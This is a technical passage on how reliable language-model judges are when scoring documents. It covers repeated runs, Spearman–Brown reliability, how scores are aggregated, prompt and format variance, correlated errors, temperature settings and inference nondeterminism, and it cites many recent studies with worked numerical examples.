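This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, applies it to a panel of different judges, where $r$ is the average correlation between two judges. For repeated scoring, the panel consists of runs of one scorer.

| ICC of one run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
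| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first few extra runs bring most of the benefit. The more consistent of Yagubyan's two judges would need three runs to reach an ICC of 0.90, and the less consistent one would need seven. Averaging $k$ runs divides the typical error in scale points by $\sqrt{k}$, so an error of 0.60 points falls to 0.35 with three runs and to 0.20 with nine.

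The formula also explains why Haldar and Hockenmaier found that alpha stayed about the same when they tried up to ten runs. Alpha measures how well single runs agree with each other, which extra runs don't change. Extra runs improve the reliability of the average, $R_k$, so the finding isn't evidence against repeated scoring.

Published figures often match the formula exactly, but they provide little independent support for it because analysts normally calculate the single-run and averaged ICCs from the same variance estimates. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), GPT-5.5 rated simulated counselling sessions three times. On one of the rating scales, the ICC was 0.85 for a single run and 0.94 for the mean of three, as the formula predicts. To test the formula, researchers could score the same documents 16 times, average the first eight runs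 and the last eight separately, and check how closely the two sets of averages agree. If errors are correlated between runs, averaging will help less than the formula predicts.

### Why some studies find so much more noise

The correlation between two runs was 0.992 in the fan-survey study, while Yagubyan's ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77. Yagubyan's judges were a little more than twice as noisy, with an error of 0.60 points compared with 0.26, but most of the gap comes from the spread of the items. Yagubyan's answers were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the ICC is lower when items differ little. The fans' ratings covered much of the scale, and their noise and correlation imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If Yagubyan's judges had scored items with that much spread, the ICC would have been about 0.96.

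Harm scores also vary little from one web page to the next, so a modest ICC on a random sample of pages could occur even if the errors are quite small.

Coarser scales reduce disagreement, but less than one might expect. With yes/no labels, agreement between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on the summary task in *Rating Roulette* and from about 0.89 to 0.97 on the mathematics conversations in Frohn's study. The models and the difficulty of the tasks must account for most of that difference. The judges in *Rating Roulette* were three open models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was the most consistent.

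A vague criterion leaves more room for runs to differ. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had the same judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges repeated them poorly for fluency. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, also found that the criterion mattered more than the judge. For each summary, they calculated a set of scores that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. On average, the set held about three of the five possible scores for relevance, but 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency, excluding almost none. The two studies agree about fluency but not about factual consistency, perhaps because a judge can reliably repeat a wrong score.

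The same pattern appears outside grading. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked DeepSeek 44 questions about one scientific paper in eight separate runs. Similarity between answers averaged 0.66 overall and 0.75 for descriptive questions, such as what data the paper used. Answers to open-ended questions varied more.

Rating texts for values is a relatively open-ended task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), people chose the most prominent of ten Schwartz values in each of 1,000 short texts. Two people chose the same value 62% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58. Their disagreement shows that many texts support more than one reading, though it doesn't prove that one model's scores will vary between runs. A rubric based on concrete content, such as slurs or instructions for violence, should give more repeatable scores than one based on how ethical a page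 is.

The choice of statistic can also make similar data look very different. Chance-corrected statistics avoid the inflated agreement rates of skewed scales, but they can make agreement look too low. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited stories had changed in the intended way. One answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98. They agreed on 98% of the stories, but kappa was 0.00 because raters who answered yes that often would agree on 98% by chance. With almost no negative cases, kappa can't show whether the raters can recognise one. The low alphas for fluency may have a similar cause if most of the summaries were fluent. A useful report would give the agreement rate, a chance-corrected statistic and the distribution of scores.

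### Mean, median or majority vote

A developer with several scores for a document has to combine them, and the method can change what happens to the document. The mean keeps more information than the median or the majority vote. Scores of 2, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2.33, but their median and majority vote are both 2, the same as for a page that scored 2 every time. The mean is therefore the natural choice for training a classifier, which can use fractional labels to learn which pages are borderline.

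The mean also has drawbacks. It assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and it can produce a score that no run gave. Four scores of 0, 0, 5 and 5 average 2.5, which suggests mildly harmful content, although two runs rated the page harmless and two rated it severely harmful. In the pipeline of Maini and colleagues, a page at that level would get an educational rewrite, which suits neither a harmless page nor a severely harmful one. Recording the spread of the scores alongside the mean would reveal such cases.

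The median is less sensitive than the mean to one unusual score. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters graded chatbot replies, and one consistently gave higher scores than the others on the main scale. Taking medians removed most of that rater's influence. If a scorer makes occasional wild errors, taking the median of repeated scores removes most of their influence too.

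Majority voting on the exact level ignores the order of the scale. For scores of 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5, the most common score is 0, although three of the five runs scored the page 3 or higher and the median is 3. Majority voting is better suited to unordered categories, such as which value a text expresses, but even there it can fail to produce a winner. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, labelled short responses for 19 Schwartz values by majority vote over three judgments, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Three different judgments would leave no majority, so this method needs a rule for ties.

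If only the cutoff matters, the developer can instead count how many runs fall on each side of it. With an odd number of runs, this vote always gives the same decision as comparing the median with the cutoff, but the mean can give a different one. For example, suppose an invented page gets a 2 in 55% of runs, a 3 in 40% and a 4 in 5%. The table shows the chance that this page counts as harmful with a cutoff at 3.

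| Rule | Chance of counting as harmful |
|---|---|
| One run | 45% |
| Majority or median of 3 runs | 43% |
| Majority or median of 11 runs | 37% |
| Mean of 11 runs, not rounded | under 1% |
| Mean of 11 runs, rounded to the nearest level | about 50% |

The unrounded mean is much stricter because the page's average score is 2.5, well below the cutoff of 3. A developer who replaces single scores with means therefore has to choose a new cutoff, or the filter will flag fewer borderline pages than before. The majority vote keeps the cutoff's original meaning, but this page's scores are so close to evenly split that the decision can still change from one set of eleven runs to the next.

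Combining scores is also difficult when a rubric assigns the highest level found anywhere in a text. If only one run in five detects a threat buried in a long page, the median and the majority vote will both discard the correct score. Taking the highest score would keep it, but would also keep every false alarm. More runs can't resolve this unless someone checks which high scores are right.

Repeated scoring is feasible on a large scale. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) collected 32 votes from Qwen3-32B on which was better in each of about 216,000 pairs of model responses, nearly seven million votes in all. A single call can provide much of the same benefit if the scorer outputs the score first and the developer can read the probabilities of the possible scores, because those probabilities give the mean that repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would approach. This doesn't work for a scorer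 that reasons first, because each chain of reasoning leads to different probabilities.

A majority vote of three on a yes/no decision rarely needs all three runs, because the third can't change the result if the first two agree. If two runs disagree on 13% of documents, doing the third run only to break ties would take an average of 2.13 runs per document instead of 3 and give the same decisions.

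## The case that the largest shifts survive averaging

A third run can settle a disagreement between two others, but all three normally use the same prompt, text and model. If the prompt makes the scorer too strict, it will be too strict in every run. On this view, repeated scoring removes only the noise between runs. It doesn't remove the errors caused by conditions the developer holds fixed, and those errors can be larger than the noise.

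### Adding conditions to the model

The simple model of a stable score plus error has no term for scoring conditions. A condition here means one combination of prompt, text shown, settings and model version. With conditions included, a score has five parts:

$$X_{dcr} = \mu + D_d + C_c + (DC)_{dc} + E_{dcr}$$

$X_{dcr}$ is the score of document $d$ under condition $c$ in run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $D_d$ is the difference between the document's average score across all conditions and $\mu$. $C_c$ is the shift that condition $c$ applies to every document. The interaction $(DC)_{dc}$ is the further change that condition $c$ makes to document $d$ in particular, for example when a truncated copy loses the only offensive paragraph. $E_{dcr}$ is run noise.

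Under a fixed condition, only $E_{dcr}$ changes from run to run. The other four parts together make up the stable score $T_d$ of the simple model, and averaging leaves them untouched. If a scorer rates every document $k$ times under one condition, the averages vary between documents by

$$\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DC}^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}$$

The common shift is missing because it is the same for every document. Same-condition reliability, which is what a developer measures by repeating runs, counts both the document variance and the interaction as stable:

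$$R_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DC}^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DC}^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}$$

The share of variance that holds across conditions counts only the document variance:

$$R_{\text{across}} = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DC}^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}$$

It is also the expected correlation between these averages and averages of $k$ runs under a different condition. The table uses invented variances of 0.70 for documents, 0.15 for the interaction and 0.15 for run noise.

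| Runs per document | Same-condition reliability | Share that holds across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The middle column follows the Spearman–Brown formula and approaches 1, while the right-hand column cannot exceed 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. A developer who only repeats runs sees only the middle column and could easily conclude that ten runs leave almost no error.

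Repeating one prompt can't reveal anything in the right-hand column. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that agreement between samples from one prompt measures only the noise in generating the answer. A developer also has to vary the wording, because a scorer that always answers a given prompt the same way can still change its answer when the wording changes. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that separating the interaction between document and prompt from run noise takes at least two runs per document under each condition. With a single run, a document whose score shifts unusually under one prompt looks the same as an unlucky draw. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, used three runs of every combination for this reason.

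### Common shifts and interactions

A common shift and an interaction have different effects on a filter. In the invented table of five documents, C and D have average scores of 2.33 and 3.33, so with a cutoff at 3, only D counts as harmful. A prompt that adds 0.8 points to every score lifts C to 3.13. Both documents then count as harmful, though D still ranks above C. Another prompt might add 0.8 to C and take 0.5 off D, giving 3.13 and 2.83. C would then rank above D, and only C would count as harmful.

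A developer can correct a common shift by moving the cutoff, or avoid it by flagging a fixed percentage of documents instead of using a fixed score. Neither method corrects an interaction, because an interaction changes the order of the documents. The two are harder to distinguish on a harm scale where most pages score 0. A more lenient prompt can't lower those pages, so it lowers only the pages above them, and part of what looks like an interaction may be a common shift limited by the bottom of the scale.

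Scoring more documents doesn't remove a common shift either. The average score of $N$ documents under one condition has an error variance of

$$\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_{DC}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{Nk}$$

and only the last two terms shrink as $N$ grows. The earlier calculation for the Dolma 3 pool gave a standard error of 0.017 points for 3,000 documents scored once. It assumed a single fixed condition. If reasonable prompts typically move the average by 0.2 points, an invented figure, the real uncertainty is about 0.2 points with 3,000 documents and still about 0.2 with three million.

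Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly drew samples of matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. One judge with one prompt scored the matches, and Messing calculated the usual 95% confidence interval for each sample. The intervals were meant to contain the average over three judges and five prompts. They performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the additional matches had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

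### How large the shared errors are

The measurements closest to value scoring come from tweet labeling. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech at a temperature of 1. They kept the definitions constant and varied the task format in 12 ways. The models answered both questions in one call, in either order, or in separate calls, read the tweets singly or in batches of six, and did or didn't add a confidence score. Each combination of model and format was run three times.

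Runs of the same combination of model and format agreed well, with a median kappa of 0.91. Reiter and colleagues then took the most common label from the three runs and compared different formats of the same model. The median kappa was 0.76, even though the vote had removed much of the run-to-run noise. Because the labels were yes or no, this drop could come from a common shift that changed the labels of borderline tweets, from an interaction between format and tweet, or from both.

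They also estimated how much each choice moves the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which 3,000 tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task format | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

The gap between the effects of rerunning the model and changing the format is larger in these totals than it would be for a single tweet, because random changes mostly cancel in a total, while a format that makes a model stricter moves many labels in the same direction. For individual documents, the fairer comparison is the fall in kappa from 0.91 between runs to 0.76 between formats, and by that measure the format still accounts for more of the disagreement than the runs do.

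Putting six tweets in a prompt raised the rate of hate-speech labels in three models and lowered it in the other four, so no single correction would have undone these shifts. A developer who corrected one model using the shift measured in another could make the error worse.

Studies disagree about how much prompt wording matters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a study of annotation for business research, rewrote one prompt in several ways while keeping its intended meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. But Messing found that wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the error variance in an average safety rating. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, none of seven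 judges was reliable in every setting, and more detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to rewording. A rubric that leaves little to interpretation may therefore reduce the interaction as well as run noise.

Run noise isn't always the smaller part, however. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts under eight sets of instructions, running each set at least twice. Each outcome was a win, loss or tie, based on verdicts with the answers in both orders. Rerunning the default instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes. Switching to instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9%, and adding a description of the task changed 23.3%. Disagreement between plain reruns accounts for about three-quarters of the first of these changes and four-fifths of the second. Averaging would have helped a good deal in both cases, as it would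 with the judges Yagubyan tested, whose single scores were noisy.

Yorke also tested a larger change to the instructions, which asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning, and dropped the steps of writing a reference answer and looking for errors. This version's outcomes changed on only 5.6% of prompts when Yorke ran it again, but they differed from the default outcomes on 41.6%. Ties rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%. A developer who chose instructions by their repeatability would have picked this version over the default without learning that it used a different threshold for ties. Yorke had no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment can't show which version was better.

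### Consistent judges with a bias

The largest audit of this problem, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covered 21 judge models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers at temperature zero, with each pair shown in both orders to measure position bias. A judge with no position bias would choose the answer in a given position 50% of the time, so the bias is the distance from 50%.

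Two judges had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Running either judge again in the same order would have returned nearly the same verdicts, including those that depended on the order.

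The variance model allows a judge to be both highly reliable and highly biased, though Norman and colleagues call this a paradox. They tested 16 of the 21 judges for both properties, and only two showed the combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of only 0.038. High repeatability therefore doesn't show whether a judge is biased. The audit also measured verdicts on pairs, whereas a value scorer usually rates one document at a time and has no second answer to favour.

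Direct scores can have the same weakness. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded students' written analyses of music under three prompting methods. It graded more harshly than teachers did under one method and more leniently under another. Taking the median of several runs did not correct either bias, because the scores hardly varied between runs.

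### Repeated calls make the same mistakes

Majority voting works best when the errors of separate calls are independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how far repeated calls depart from independence by sampling each judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two calls was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together.

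Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey sampling to turn such a correlation into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, five calls to a Qwen3 judge count as between 1.02 and 1.05 independent votes, and five calls to a MiniMax judge as about 1.3. Consistent with this, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions of the accuracy of such panels were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, and by 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

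These correlations are consistent with independent run noise. Yang and colleagues counted errors against the correct answer, so if a judge's stable verdict on a pair is wrong, nearly every call will be wrong, even when the small random departures from that verdict are independent.

The same thing happens on questions with definite answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from a law school admission test five times each. All five answers matched on 97.4% of the questions, and taking a majority vote did not change its accuracy, which was also 97.4%. A small distilled model gave five matching answers on 22% of the questions, and voting raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 55.8%.

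Agreement between runs is a weak guide to which scores to trust. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers to exam questions, 50 for each question in a set of results. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Its most common answer was right on 52% of these high-agreement entries, compared with 48% of all GPQA entries, so strong agreement added very little information.

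Agreement between runs was a better indicator of accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer to GPQA questions was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when agreement was high. Most web pages are much easier to classify than GPQA questions are to answer, so these error rates shouldn't carry over to harm scoring.

A scorer's stated confidence is a similarly weak guide. Reiter and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with how often their labels matched other labels of the same tweet. On average, the two differed by 7 to 10 percentage points when the other label came from another run of the same model and format, and by 16 to 22 points when it came from a human annotator.

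### Varying the conditions between runs

A developer planning five runs can use five wordings of the prompt, or several models, for the same number of calls. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends this kind of variation for position bias, because randomizing the order of two answers turns a fixed bias into noise, which averaging can reduce.

If every document goes through the same $k$ randomly chosen conditions, with one run in each, the interaction shrinks along with the run noise:

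$$R_{\text{across}} = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + (\sigma_{DC}^2 + \sigma_E^2)/k}$$

With the variances from the worked example, two runs under different conditions give 0.82, the same as an unlimited number of runs under one condition. Five such runs give 0.92 and ten give 0.96. The error from the common shift also shrinks, because its variance falls to $\sigma_C^2/k$.

Using the same set of conditions for every document matters because, if each document gets its own random draw, one page may be scored mostly with strict prompts and another mostly with lenient ones. The shifts that those prompts cause across all documents then add noise to the comparison between the two pages.

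Messing studied 141 chatbot responses to hazardous prompts, which three judge models rated as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the error variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

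Those projections are for an average over many responses, where run noise is already small, but Messing notes that run noise is a large component for individual items. The Chatbot Arena data are more relevant to filtering because they concern single matches. When judges rated answers from 1 to 5, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0% to 72.5%. Some of that gain may come from averaging 15 ratings instead of using one.

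Randomizing conditions averages out only the effects that differ between them. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models of this kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was no better than the best single model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

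*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for judgments about safe and unsafe answers, with ten open models worth 2.89 independent judges. Both results are still better than repeating one model. Five of Kohli's models were worth about two votes on average, while five calls to one of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested were worth 1.0 to 1.3, although the tasks differed.

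The conditions must also be equally acceptable ways of asking the same question. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the rubric, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Averaging a whole page's score with that of its first few paragraphs would break this rule. If the harmful passage comes later, the truncated copy's score pulls the average towards a wrong answer.

### Documents with nearly the same score

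If two documents have equal underlying scores, averaging more runs cannot put them in a meaningful order. With $k$ runs each, the difference between their averages has a typical size of $\sigma_E\sqrt{2/k}$. This difference shrinks as $k$ grows, but either document remains equally likely to score higher.

A small gap is almost as difficult. If the noise follows a bell curve and the underlying scores differ by $\delta$, putting the two documents in the right order 95% of the time takes about

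$$k = \frac{5.4\,\sigma_E^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. With the run-noise variance of 0.27 from the invented table of five documents, a gap of half a point takes six runs, a gap of 0.1 points takes about 146, and a gap of 0.01 points takes more than 14,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

If two documents have the same average score across all conditions, scoring them under only one prompt can hide the tie, because a prompt may raise one document's score more than the other's. Repeated runs with that prompt will then increase confidence that one document ranks higher, even though another prompt may reverse the order.

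In Yorke's reruns, outcomes changed far more often near ties. Yorke used a separate run to measure how clearly the judge preferred one answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the preference was 0, rerunning the default instructions changed 43.4% of outcomes. The rate fell to 33.8% at 0.5, 17.6% at 1, and about 5% at the two highest levels.

Most ties don't matter to a filter, because most web pages score 0 and a developer who treats those pages alike doesn't need to rank them. A document whose underlying score lies at the cutoff does cause problems, because half of its averages will fall on each side no matter how many runs go into them.

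## Whether temperature zero makes scores repeat

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but hosted models often still return different scores for identical requests, so a document can still cross the cutoff between runs. Even a score that never changes doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one.

### From token probabilities to a score

Before writing each token, a language model computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write. The software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and converts them into probabilities:

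$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the differences between logits, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the largest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

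Suppose a scorer gives a page a 2 with probability 0.2, a 3 with probability 0.5 and a 4 with probability 0.3. The table shows how temperature affects its scores.

| Temperature | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 3.06 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 3.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 3.13 | 0.57 |
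| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

At temperature zero, the page gets a 3 every time, even though the model gave half of its probability to other scores. A page for which the model put 99% of its probability on 3 would also get ten 3s in ten runs, so repeated scoring can't distinguish the two pages.

Lowering the temperature to zero also changes the stable score, in this example from 3.1 to 3.0. The change can be much larger. If the probabilities were 0.45 for a 2, 0.30 for a 3 and 0.25 for a 4, the mean score at a temperature of 1 would be 2.8, and 55% of runs would reach a cutoff of 3. At zero, every run would give the page a 2, so it would never count as harmful.

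### Using the probabilities themselves

If a service returns token probabilities, a developer can skip the draw and calculate the average score directly:

$$S = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

For the page in the table, this probability-weighted score is 3.1. The same probabilities give the standard deviation and the chance of reaching the cutoff, so one call is enough to identify a borderline page.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains the weighted score's advantage over greedy decoding by the information that greedy decoding discards. Greedy decoding gives two texts the same score whenever they share the same most probable score, even if their probabilities for the other scores are quite different. The weighted score includes those probabilities, so it can separate the two texts.

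Several tokens may express the same answer, for example "Yes" and "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express a verdict and divides by the total for all permitted verdicts. It also examines a commercial service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens. Twenty tokens should usually be enough for a six-level harm scale, but could leave out many scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

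*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. They had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers and checked how often each model preferred the answer people preferred. The probability-weighted mean beat the most probable judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, using the mean raised accuracy on one collection from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for a small Llama model.

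Much of this gain came from breaking ties. The most probable scores were equal for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and on those pairs using the mean gave the right answer about 70% of the time. A filter with one cutoff would probably gain less, because it doesn't need to separate every pair of documents. The gains were smaller on the safety questions, at 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Llama.

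Some evidence also comes from longer documents. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) scored companies' climate disclosures and found that probability-weighted scores separated "A-List" companies from the others better than the single score the model wrote did. *JudgeMoE* (2026) used the full score probabilities from several judges to decide how much weight to give each judge. It found that summary measures of uncertainty added little beyond those probabilities.

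The advantage shrinks when the scorer reasons first, because the probabilities then concentrate on fewer scores. Wang and colleagues report that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it.

### What happens at lower temperatures

In measurements of repeated scores, a lower temperature usually reduces run noise a great deal. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 30 chatbot responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, on a scale from −10 to +10. The model scored each response five times at each of three temperatures.

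| Temperature | Average standard deviation per response | Median standard deviation | Rank correlation with intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The noise rose about fifteenfold between temperatures zero and 1, to 1.01 points, but that is only 5% of the scale's 20-point range. It was also uneven across responses, with a median still at zero at temperature 0.5, so at least half of the responses got the same score in all five runs.

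The steady correlation gives only limited support for using temperature 1, because it compares the average of five runs with the level of sycophancy the researchers requested, rather than one run with another. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, and the responses came from only three levels, the two extremes and the middle. A scorer can rank such different texts correctly even if its scores vary too much between runs to separate a 2 from a 3 near a cutoff.

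Setting the temperature to zero makes scores more consistent for some models than for others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) tested five models on answers from a company's chatbot. Each model rated every answer for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to zero almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature zero than at 1.

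Completeness, the most open-ended of the three criteria, had the least consistent scores. Even Gemini, which was very consistent on most questions at a temperature of 1, gave a few answers a 0 for accuracy in some runs and a 1 in others.

Average scores stayed about the same at both temperatures, but they differed between models. Claude gave one answer almost no credit for relevance or accuracy because the answer described business tools instead of the assistant's own abilities, while GPT and Gemini rated it highly. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove such differences. Some of the variation between runs may have come from the software that read the scores, since Lau reports that badly formatted replies led to wrong or missing values.

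Judgments of paired answers show a similar pattern. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to zero, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining flips may come from changes in the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

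Other studies found that temperature had almost no effect, but like Verma and colleagues, they measured only averages. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers. When it had no reference solution, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the rate of inconsistent judgments barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

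A developer who plans to average several runs may do better at a higher temperature. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that a single run was right 72.5% of the time at zero and 71.7% at 1. Combining eight runs raised accuracy to 77.1% at zero and 81.5% at 1. Sampling at 1 lets the average include less likely scores that greedy decoding leaves out. The runs at zero must also have differed, because combining eight identical runs could not have improved on one.

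### Why identical requests can differ at zero

The differences come from rounding, and they reach the score in five steps.

1. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.
2. Each logit is the result of many long sums. Servers process requests together in batches, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide these sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition.
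3. On a shared endpoint, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment.
4. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may come out on top.
5. The model builds all later text on the token it has just picked. If it reasons before scoring, one changed word can send the argument in another direction and lead to a different score.

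Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. The company also found that a GPU gave different results when it calculated one row of a matrix multiplication alone and then as part of a large batch. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, so a common explanation for the variation, the random order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish their work, was mostly wrong.

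Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) show the role of near-ties most clearly in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared its most probable token at 32,640 points. In one test, batching changed that token 62 times. Every change happened where the two largest logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of 4.3% of the points. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

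The precision of the number format also matters. On one GPU, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 in a more precise 16-bit format, and none in a 32-bit format. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap between the top two logits were no larger than 0.375. At a gap of that size, the top token is about 1.45 times as probable as the next one. If the same figure held for a value scorer, batching would almost never change the score of the page in the first table, where a 3 is 1.67 times as probable as a 4. It could occasionally change the score of a page with a 55% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 3.

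In the same study, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap at more than half of the points in texts of 384 tokens. Web pages vary in length, so a scorer that gives repeatable scores on a few pages of one length may not do so on the rest.

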